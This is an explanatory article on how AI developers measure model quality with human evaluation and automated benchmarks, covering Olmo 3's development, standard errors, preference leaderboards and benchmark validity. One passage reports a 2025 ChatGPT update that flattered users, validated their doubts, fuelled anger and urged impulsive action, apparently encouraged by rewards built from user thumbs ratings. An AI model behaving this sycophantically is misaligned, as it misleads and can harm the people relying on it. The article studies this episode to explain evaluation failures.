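# Human Evaluation and Automated Benchmarks in AI Development: How Each Measures Model Quality and Why Benchmarks Become Unreliable

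## How developers measure a model while building it

Developers of AI language models judge their models mainly by human evaluation and automated benchmarks. In human evaluation, people judge a model's outputs by rating, comparing, grading or using them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer runs on the model and scores by a fixed rule. Developers use both methods long before the public sees any score, because building a model means repeatedly deciding which of two versions is better.

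A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its parameters, a very large number of values, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. The long first stage of training, on general text, is called pretraining. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers show the model good answers to imitate, train it to prefer better answers to worse ones, and reward outputs that pass a check.

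### The decisions that need a measure

Commercial laboratories publish little about the choices they make while building a model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle releases its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of one family of models stage by stage. The larger of the two sizes, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model.

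The team chose the training data first, and this step took the most comparisons. To set the proportions of different topics and sources, they trained many models of only 30 million parameters, each on a different blend. They scored every model, fitted a formula that predicts the scores from the blend, and picked the blend with the best predicted scores. They generally trained five models for each topic or source, so 24 web topics would require about 120 models. Models this small do little better than chance on many exam questions, so the team measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which improves well before the model can produce that answer.

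The team next chose data for midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. For mathematics alone, it considered 25 sources and made 80 short training runs. A standard run mixed five billion tokens from the candidate source with five billion tokens of web text, and the team compared the result with a run on web text only. It then tested promising sources from all subjects in five main rounds of full-length trials. Some blends scored higher in one subject but lower in another, so the team had to decide how much weight to give each subject. A blend heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning scored 60.8 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the blend the team finally used, but only 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside the sciences, compared with 77.4.

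Developers routinely compare checkpoints. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), the announcement of a testing tool, describes developers rerunning benchmarks on a new checkpoint whenever they change the data, architecture or settings, or move to a larger size. These comparisons have to be quick. In the first stage of post-training, the Olmo team trained with four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) in parallel for 36 hours. They then spent about 12 hours evaluating the results, merging checkpoints and confirming their choice.

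Later in post-training, there are fewer candidates and the differences between them are harder to quantify. For the version meant for ordinary chat, the team varied the learning rate, the amount of data and the limits on answer length. They took two candidates into the last stage, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but made a better impression on the people who tried it. They chose the final checkpoint based on its average score, the length of its answers and another round of people trying it out. While the team was developing the recipe for its reasoning models on the smaller model size, evaluation took between 10 and 20% of the computing budget.

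Developers decide whether to release each version only once, so they can wait for slower evidence. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, says that a laboratory works to improve its scores on about 50 benchmarks and publishes a subset of them at the end. Developers still use human comparisons for qualities that benchmarks cannot measure. To show why these comparisons matter, Lambert cites a week in February 2026 when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The models' headline scores were nearly the same, and people learned how the two differed by working with them.

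### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark prompts a model with each task in a set, grades each output as correct or incorrect, and averages the results over all the tasks. The grader may be an answer key, a test program, another model or a person.

MMLU, for many years one of the most widely used benchmarks, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, uses one of its high-school mathematics questions as an example. The question is how many ways there are to put four distinguishable balls into two indistinguishable boxes, and the choices are 7, 11, 16 and 8. The prompt consists of the question, the four choices labelled A to D, and "Answer:", which makes the model more likely to reply with a letter. A short program reads the first few tokens of the reply and takes the first A, B, C or D. The correct answer is D, so the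 model scores 1 for a D and 0 for anything else. A model that answers 14,000 of 16,000 questions correctly scores 87.5%, and blind guessing would give about 25%.

Developers can carry out each of these steps in different ways. Raschka's program, a teaching example, would misread "The answer is D" because the first letter it accepts is the "a" in "answer". Developers who test a model straight after pretraining often skip the written reply and compare the probabilities the model gives the four options. They also put several solved examples in the prompt, since a model at that stage has not learned to respond to a question on its own.

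A coding item needs a different grader. The task might be to write a Python function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second largest. The model writes the function, and a test program runs it on inputs with known results. The list 3, 9, 4 must give 4, while the correct result for 5, 5, 2 depends on how the item's author decided to treat ties. The item usually counts as solved only if every test passes.

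Since a model can write different code each time, developers often let it try more than once and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all fail. If three of ten attempts pass, those same attempts give a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of about 92%.

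For agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, developers expand the prompt into a harness, a loop of instructions, tools and stored context around the model. The harness can affect the score more than the model does. Lambert cites one environment in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, on which Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that people had built by hand for that environment. A thorough automated run of a modern set of agent benchmarks can also cost more than $100,000.

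### Kinds of human evaluation

In the simplest kind of human evaluation, a rater scores each answer on a scale. In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A preference leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models using many such votes from the public. In expert grading, someone who knows the field, such as a doctor or a programmer, grades the output, often using a written list of criteria. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a model to two groups of users and compares the results. The last kind is the vibe test, which *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) defines as trying one or more models on a specific task and judging them by subjective criteria.

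For its vibe tests, the Olmo team asked each candidate checkpoint a set of questions and read the answers themselves. Such a test takes little preparation. A public leaderboard is slower, and Raschka notes that it doesn't give developers instant feedback on a new variant, which makes it hard to use during active development.

### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable. It would be just as reliable if used to measure height, but it would lack construct validity.

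A model's benchmark score can change from run to run even when the questions stay the same, because most models generate text partly at random. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of their post-training benchmarks three times on 14 models and calculated how much the scores varied. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 0.2 points on MMLU. Lambert advises treating a gap of about one point between two companies' announced scores as noise.

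The same project showed that a score can be repeatable without measuring what it is meant to measure. GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems. In one experiment, the team added chat-formatted training data containing special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The resulting model scattered those markers through its answers and scored 0 on GSM8K, compared with 49.4 for a version trained without them. When the team wrote the markers as ordinary text instead, the score was 46.0. The model that scored 0 had lost little of its arithmetic ability. The team attributed the drop mainly to the program that extracts the answers, and running the test again would presumably have produced another 0.

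CruxEval asks a model to predict the output of a short program, or the input that would produce a given output. The team considered this a relevant skill that none of their other benchmarks covered, but they left CruxEval out of the average for code because its scores fluctuated so much from one checkpoint to the next. Repeating a noisy test and averaging the results can make it usable, but this takes more computing.

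Human judgments can also fail in both ways. Two raters may disagree about the same pair of answers, or a whole panel may consistently choose an answer just because it sounds more confident.

### The standard error of a score

Even a model that gave identical answers every time would have an uncertain score, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions that its authors could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. What developers want to know is the model's average over the whole pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical distance between the sample result and that average, is

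√(p(1 − p)/n).

A checkpoint that scores 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or about 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 71% to 79%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Many benchmarks have fewer than 500. HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems, has 164, so a score of 80% on it has a standard error of about 3.1 points.

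Developers care more about differences between checkpoints. Suppose they test a second checkpoint on its own sample of 500 questions and it also scores near 75%. The standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 1.9²), or about 2.7 points. The second checkpoint would have to lead by more than five points before the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Establishing a one-point lead this way would require more than 14,000 questions per checkpoint, and one point is a respectable gain for a single change to the training data.

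Testing both checkpoints on the same questions usually makes the difference between their scores much more precise. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, so an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores, and the effect largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In Miller's formula, the squared standard error of the difference is SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂, where r is the correlation between the two checkpoints' results, question by question. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 2.7 points to 1.9. This requires nothing extra, and Ai2 built its tool to compare two checkpoints question by question for the same reason. Even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions, though there would be no gain if the correlation were zero.

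The simple formula can also make a score look too precise. It holds only if the questions are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or the same question in ten languages. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the simple one. Even a small standard error is not evidence of construct validity. Adding questions to GSM8K, for example, would have made the Olmo team's score of zero more precise without making it a better measure of math ability.

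### When the two measures disagree

The Olmo team had to choose between benchmark scores and human testers' judgments while post-training their chat model. Training on preferred and rejected answers tends to make a model long-winded because the preferred answer is often the longer one, so the team limited the difference in length between the two. The resulting model was more concise but scored lower on benchmarks, particularly in mathematics. The team's own testers almost uniformly preferred it in the vibe tests, and the team followed their judgment. After the final stage of training, the concise version also scored higher on the benchmarks, perhaps because that stage capped the length of answers and a concise model could do more within the cap.

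There is a dispute over which measure should decide when human judges prefer one version of a model and the benchmarks favour another. In this case, the version people preferred also proved better by the other standard, but only later, and nobody could have known that from the scores at the time. Testers could just as easily have been charmed by a pleasant style while the benchmarks registered a real loss of skill. Developers seldom have time to wait and find out which has happened.

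## The case for relying mainly on human testing

People who favor relying mainly on human testing argue that benchmarks can cover only some kinds of work. A computer can score a task only if someone has written down beforehand what a correct result looks like. Much of what people want from a model, such as a persuasive letter, an attractive web page or sensible advice, can be good in many different ways. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that most AI benchmarks consist of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike a lot of human work.

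Human testing can also catch failures that a benchmark's designers didn't think to test for. Someone reading an answer can object to anything in it, for instance that it is twice as long as it needs to be or answers a slightly different question. When a company's standing depends on its score on a narrow test, its staff will also look for ways to raise that score, including some that do nothing for users.

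Surge AI, a company that recruits and manages raters for AI laboratories, makes all of these arguments. It cites an item from IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, that checks whether a model can make the letter n appear three times. The company argues that tests of this kind cannot measure whether a model writes good copy or holds a meaningful conversation. It says that researchers at the leading laboratories leave benchmark scores to the marketing department and treat human evaluation as their "gold standard".

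Surge AI sells human evaluation, so this claim needs support from other sources. Its practice is also more mixed than its slogans suggest. It calls automated benchmarks essential, though narrow, in an account of its work for Microsoft. It also builds its own benchmarks, including Riemann-bench, on which every leading model at first scored below 40%.

### What laboratories report

Like Surge, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams building agents, credits human graders with "gold standard quality". But it also calls them expensive and slow, and advises teams to use them sparingly. The guide recommends test programs where they work, model judges (language models used as graders) where a task needs more flexibility, and people for additional validation. It reserves structured studies with trained raters for checking model judges and evaluating subjective outputs. The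 team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, began with feedback from employees and users. It later added automated tests, first for narrow traits such as concision and then for harder ones such as over-engineering.

Microsoft paid for a large human comparison of its own model in 2026. The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), presents the comparison as a supplement to benchmarks. The launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, says that human preferences show directly whether benchmark gains make a model better to use. The Olmo team's choice of a chat model depended partly on people trying it out, so even for that team, it is a little too strong to say, as Lambert tells students, that developers choose data, settings and final checkpoints from benchmark numbers.

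Surge is right that laboratories treat human judgment as a standard, in the sense that they check cheaper measures against it, but they make most of their decisions with those measures.

### Independent support

Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, so he has a professional interest in defending them. Yet in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), he argues that the usual way of building a reasoning test no longer works. Such tests used text-only tasks that computers could grade easily, that experts could do in several hours and that models did worse than experts. Leading models now do so well on these tasks that the scores no longer separate them. One of his remedies is to accept outputs that are hard to grade and submit them to institutions where people already judge one another's work. A model could compete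 for a best-paper award, submit an article to a law review or enter a short-story contest. The judges would apply standards their profession has developed over many years, so the evaluator wouldn't have to invent new ones.

Human grading used to be too expensive for large benchmarks. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast conversation, Tom Adamczewski explains that nobody could afford to have people grade a thousand items. But some recent tests consist of one large piece of work, such as writing a compiler from scratch, and running the model may cost tens of thousands of dollars. Paying an expert to grade the result for a few days would add comparatively little.

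Burnham doesn't want to abandon benchmarks, and in the same conversation he suggests that they are in a golden age. Another of his remedies is a set of unsolved math problems whose solutions a program can check. His argument supports human testing mainly for tasks where a program can't check the answer.

Lambert bases his case on his own use of the models. In *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that he barely looked at the scores when Anthropic and OpenAI released their coding models in the same week. After a few days with both, he judged GPT-5.3-Codex slightly better at finding and fixing bugs, but it needed more detailed instructions for mundane jobs and could skip files or put things in odd places. Opus 4.6 generally understood what he wanted. Both ignored instructions when he queued several at once. These behaviors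 can matter more to someone choosing a tool than a one-point difference in benchmark scores.

They are also the impressions of one experienced user. Lambert reports that many of his most trusted friends swear by Codex, but he has been unable to get the same advantage from it. A whole community can also misjudge a new model. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the general feeling was that Google had retaken the lead. Within about three months, Lambert wrote that Google had effectively no impact on the best coding agents. More formal protocols make evaluations less dependent on one person's habits or the mood at the time.

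### Rating one answer, comparing two

For every prompt, Microsoft AI had a rater score each of two answers separately (an absolute rating) and then compare them side by side. The comparisons were blind, so raters didn't know which model had written which answer.

The team first assembled 1,276 English tasks, 30% of which were conversations with several turns. Experts wrote some of the prompts to cover a planned range of uses, and others came from the logs of Copilot, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The team left out prompts that contained personal information, lacked context or tried to provoke bad behaviour, as well as any that needed a coding environment, image generation or outside tools. Open questions, brainstorming and advice, and writing tasks each made up 13–14% of the set.

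Surge supplied the raters, native English speakers who had passed a screening in fact-checking, reading comprehension and instruction following. Raters first marked each answer separately as having no, minor or major issues on each of five dimensions: instruction following, factuality, conciseness and relevance, completeness, and style and tone. They used a search engine to help check facts. They then compared the two answers on a seven-point scale from "much worse" (−1.5) to "much better" (1.5).

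Raters preferred Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of comparisons, preferred Sonnet in 45% and called 6% ties. The average on the seven-point scale was 0.07 in MAI-Thinking-1's favour, with a margin of error of 0.06. The separate ratings help explain this narrow lead. On a scale from −1 to 1, MAI-Thinking-1 was ahead by 0.11 on conciseness and 0.08 on style, and the two models were about level on the other three dimensions.

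Against Opus 4.6, a stronger Anthropic model, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% of comparisons and lost 52%. It was again ahead on conciseness and style but slightly behind on the other three dimensions. The five differences add up to a 0.03 lead for MAI-Thinking-1, yet raters preferred Opus. Either some faults mattered much more than others, or the raters liked something in Opus's answers that the five dimensions didn't cover.

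An absolute rating can locate a fault, but it separates good answers poorly, since two good answers of different quality may both receive "no issues" on every dimension. A side-by-side comparison reveals smaller differences, but it is purely relative, so a model can win every comparison with inadequate answers. Raters using either protocol will miss a plausible error unless they check it, and they can't see a fault that takes weeks of use to appear. They also disagree with one another and shift their standards over time.

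The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Sonnet scored 59.1% and MAI-Thinking-1 46.0%. Microsoft's raters could not have noticed that gap, because the team had excluded tasks that needed tools.

### Expert grading against a rubric

For specialised work, an expert first writes a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each part earns. Other experts then mark the answers against it. Ideally, two experts mark each answer and then resolve any disagreements.

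Burnham's example for this is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils who write out full proofs. As he describes it to Epoch AI, judges receive extensive rubrics beforehand, and two of them mark every solution. They revise the rubrics when contestants solve problems in unexpected ways, and they argue over the marks. Google submitted its model's solutions anonymously, and the judges' marks were high enough for a gold medal. Burnham thinks companies could do something similar with their own staff. A senior insurance adjuster who already signs off junior colleagues' reports could review a model's report too.

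Expert graders can find an error in a proof that would convince anyone else, and they can use the rubric to record where the answer went wrong. But they can overlook a strength or fault that the rubric omits, so the Olympiad judges keep revising theirs. Expert grading also works less well where the profession has no settled standard. Anthropic advises that two experts should be able to reach the same verdict on a task independently, but notes that they may disagree on whether a research report is comprehensive. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks of professional work, also rely on human graders.

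### Staff use and tests on live users

In April 2025, OpenAI's staff and its users reached different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT updates. OpenAI runs its benchmarks and safety tests, and experienced model designers spend considerable time talking to the new version. In these "vibe checks", which have no fixed scoring, the designers compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles and their own sense of what feels right. OpenAI then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

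The 25 April update generally did well on benchmarks, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

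The episode is good evidence that people can notice a fault even when there is no test for it, since OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not asked the testers to look for it. But the episode also counts against trusting every kind of human judgment, because users liked the model. Someone who receives a flattering answer may well press thumbs-up. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings to the rewards used in training, so the A/B test probably favoured some of the same behaviour that the training had encouraged.

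Staff can find odd behaviour before users do, but they report impressions, and OpenAI's managers had to weigh their vague unease against favourable statistics. The company has since committed to blocking a release on qualitative grounds even when the A/B results look good.

An A/B test can measure whether people finish their tasks and whether they come back. It reveals little about why one version did better, and users encounter any serious fault before the developers know about it. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, combined a live test with blind comparisons. For two weeks in November 2025, it sent a growing share of its traffic to preliminary versions of Grok 4.1 without telling users. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new model to the old one in 64.78% of the blind comparisons. The announcement omits the number of votes, so readers can't judge how precise that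 figure is.

### From votes to ratings

A laboratory comparing two models can simply count votes. A preference leaderboard may rank more than a hundred models, many of which seldom meet, so it needs a way to combine votes from different pairs. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each language model i a single score sᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

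1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, the gap between A and C is twice as large. The formula then predicts that A will beat C in 69% of votes, even if nobody has compared them.

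A computer can find the scores by starting with all models equal and calculating how many wins each should have had against its opponents. It then raises the scores of models that won more than predicted and lowers the scores of those that won less. It repeats both steps until the predicted and actual wins match for every model. The resulting scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable.

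Only the differences between scores matter, so a leaderboard can choose where its scale starts and how large a point is. Chatbot Arena uses the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. When xAI released Grok 4.1, it announced a "commanding" lead of 31 points over the best model from any other company. On this scale, voters would choose Grok over that model about 54 times in 100.

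### How many votes a small preference takes

Two checkpoints of one model may differ by even less. Suppose 52% of all possible votes would go to the newer one. For a nearly even split, the standard error of the observed share is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of votes. A 95% interval of plus or minus 2 points therefore requires (1.96 × 0.5/0.02)² votes, or about 2,400.

The developer would still miss the preference half the time with that many votes, because the interval includes 50% whenever the observed share falls below 52%. With about 4,900 votes, the standard error is 0.71 points, and the developer can rule out an even split if the observed share is above 51.4%. The true share of 52% is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so the developer has an 80% chance of detecting the preference. The number of votes needed falls quickly as the preference grows.

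| True share for the better model | Votes for a 95% margin equal to its lead over 50% | Votes for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9,600 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 380 | 780 |
| 60% | 100 | 190 |

These figures leave out ties. Like the simple formula for benchmark scores, they also assume independence, so several votes from one rater or on one prompt provide less information than the same number of independent votes.

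Microsoft's comparison of MAI-Thinking-1 with Sonnet 4.6 falls into the difficult range. Excluding ties, MAI-Thinking-1 won about 52% of roughly 1,200 comparisons. If one rater judged each task, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 55%. Raters also recorded how strongly they preferred an answer on a seven-point scale, and the interval for the average score only just excludes zero. These results are compatible with both Microsoft AI's claim at launch that users preferred its model and the description of parity on another Microsoft page.

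### When two versions of one model compete

A developer could try to save votes by entering both versions on a leaderboard and comparing their scores. The Bradley–Terry model is weakest when comparing related models like these. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. For pairs of related models, they multiplied the score gap in the formula by k, giving k(sᵢ − sⱼ), and estimated k from the votes. A value of 1 would mean that related models follow the same rule as unrelated ones.

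The multiplier k was 1.37 for different versions of one model, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76. It was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models.

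An old idea in the theory of choice likely explains this. Someone comparing two recordings of the same piece of music ignores what they share and chooses by the few details that differ, so even a slightly better recording wins often. When someone compares a recording with something quite different, personal taste matters more and the votes divide more evenly. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes tended to be more one-sided when two models' answers were more alike in wording. The size of the effect between versions depends on how the analyst treats ties, and the multiplier fell to 1.21 when all ties were included. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, with wider intervals.

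Correcting for this effect hardly changes the leaderboard. The average model moved by 2.2 points and none by more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more when a developer wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, win rates inferred from votes against other models stayed about 2.5 percentage points off no matter how many votes there were, an error large enough that it could completely hide a 52% preference for one version.

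Direct votes between the two versions avoid the problem. About 260 of these votes gave the win rate with a typical error of 3 points, which is enough to confirm a large improvement but far too few to confirm a small one. Voters also called a tie more often between versions of one model (44% of contests) than between unrelated models (35%). At the 44% rate, a developer would need about 8,750 votes to get 4,900 decisive ones.

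### Cost and time

Laboratories publish little about what they pay for human evaluation. Microsoft AI describes its protocol in detail but not its price, and Burnham found little information on graders' pay for the Remote Labor Index. The hours are easier to estimate. If a rater takes ten minutes to read two answers, check the facts and record a judgment, 4,900 comparisons take about 820 hours, or a week's work for about twenty people. At an assumed $50 an hour, wages come to about $41,000, before the supplier's fee and the cost of preparing the tasks.

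That is less than the $100,000 or more that a thorough automated run of agent benchmarks can cost, so human testing isn't always more expensive. But its cost grows quickly when developers have many candidates to compare. Comparing each of the Olmo team's 80 short mathematics runs with a baseline at this precision would take raters about 65,000 hours, even if models at such an early stage could hold a conversation.

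Human testing is also slow. Anthropic says an A/B test needs days or weeks to give a clear result, and xAI's live comparison lasted two weeks. The Olmo team, which settled on a learning rate in about 12 hours, could not have waited that long. Burnham concedes to Epoch AI that evaluators who rely on human judges will no longer be able to test an interesting new model as soon as it appears, but he considers the delay acceptable because the results are more informative.

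## The case for automated benchmarks

Automated benchmarks avoid that delay. A developer can run one on each checkpoint as soon as it is ready, without recruiting anyone. Small runs are also cheap. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) ran four models on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three attempts at each, for about $115. The same money would buy about 14 side-by-side comparisons from a human evaluator who is paid $50 an hour and takes ten minutes for each.

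Outsiders can repeat a benchmark run if its tasks and tests are public. Dong and colleagues altered the tests to print extra measurements, and they re-scored runs that others had released from eight benchmarks. By contrast, a researcher can seldom ask the raters in an old comparison a different question.

Developers can also use a benchmark to compare models released years apart if they keep the test the same, but they often change it. Dong and colleagues checked 57 model cards (the documents that laboratories publish with their models) from 2024 to 2026. Only about a third of the agent results on a typical card were comparable with those for the same laboratory's previous flagship. For the rest, the laboratory had changed the benchmark, its version, the selection of tasks or the harness.

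### Work that raters would misjudge

A program can check some work more reliably than a person can. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, gives a model the documentation for an existing program and a copy that it can run but not read, and the model must write a new program that behaves identically. Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark, told Epoch AI that models have managed this for a text-conversion tool whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. A rater reading that much code could easily miss a mistake that changes one character of the output, but a computer can compare the two programs' outputs exactly.

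Raters would also struggle to judge speed by reading code. On one task that Dong and colleagues reran, three models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5's solutions had a median speedup of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two.

### Hardt's argument from history

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview about his new book, he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay that previews the book, he accepts the usual criticisms that benchmarks narrow researchers' goals, invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do, but asks why they worked anyway.

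Researchers traditionally divide a collection of data into a training set and a test set, use the training set however they like, and rank their models on the test set. According to statistical theory, they should restrict access to the test set, because people who use it repeatedly may fit their models to it. But machine learning researchers put their test sets online and competed on them for years.

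Benchmark results have changed the direction of AI research at least twice. In 1987, according to Quanta Magazine, the first benchmark from DARPA, a US defence research agency, showed that the most advanced speech-recognition systems could not beat simple statistical methods. The result helped bring on a long decline in funding. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into categories, and researchers turned to deep learning. Hardt calls the resulting norm the "iron rule" of machine learning. Under this rule, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains, researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier ones on a relevant benchmark.

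This history is weak evidence on its own. Researchers also gained faster processors and much more data during the 2010s, and no one can observe how the field would have progressed without benchmarks.

Hardt has better evidence, which is that model rankings carried over from one dataset to another. Researchers often tried out designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, before scaling them up to ImageNet. The two benchmarks were later found to rank popular models in largely the same order. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could while matching its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes in his 2026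 book that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models.

### Valid scores and valid rankings

A score of 90% is valid if the model answers about 90% of similar questions correctly. A ranking is valid if the models with higher scores really are better. In this invented example, a developer tests three models on a familiar benchmark and then on new questions of the same kind. The last two columns show two possible outcomes.

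| Model | Familiar benchmark | New questions, ranking valid | New questions, ranking invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% | 70% |
| B | 84% | 71% | 79% |
| C | 75% | 60% | 62% |

The familiar scores are too high in both cases. If the ranking is valid, a developer who chose model A because of its score chose correctly, but a hospital that required 85% accuracy would have been wrong to accept the model. If the ranking is invalid, perhaps because A's training included many similar questions, the developer chose wrongly too.

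In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford calls these two uses of a benchmark a compass and a certificate, and argues that researchers who defend benchmarks and policy experts who attack them are often talking about different uses. A developer who follows a bad compass wastes a training cycle, but a bad certificate can harm people who had no part in the testing. Most decisions during development need only a compass, though the decision to release a model comes closer to needing a certificate.

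A little algebra shows how a faulty test can still rank models correctly. Suppose a benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions and its answer key is wrong on a share e of them, at random. A model that is right on a share a of the questions will match the key on

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a model that is truly 90% accurate scores 82%, and one that is truly 80% accurate scores 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher as long as less than half the key is wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of research by Hardt's group, reports that benchmark builders with only unreliable labellers do best to collect just one label per item. This is presumably because the same effort then covers more items. The ranking can be wrong if one model tends to make the same mistakes as the key, since that model gains points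 from the errors while the others lose them.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested both kinds of validity by building new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, then gave online workers the original labelling instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of models on both sets.

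Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. On one measure, the best ImageNet model lost the equivalent of about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
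| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The swap near the top means little, because those models were less than half a point apart on the old test. Across all the models, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if their gains had come from years of tuning to the old images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were just a little harder, since choosing the easiest images from their pool recovered nearly all the original accuracy.

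The experiment shows that a ranking can remain valid after heavy public use of a test. Koyejo points out that the experiment covers only one kind of change, a new and harder sample of the same task.

### Rankings of language models

ImageNet models generally learned from the same training images, so researchers could use their scores to compare model designs. Language models learn from different and often secret collections of text, and some have trained on far more material resembling a given test than others have. Hardt compares this to ranking students when some have crammed for the exam.

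Researchers often measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ. It is the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it ranges from −1 to 1. In the invented table, swapping A and B reverses one pair out of three, so τ is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.9 means that the rankings agree on 95% of pairs.

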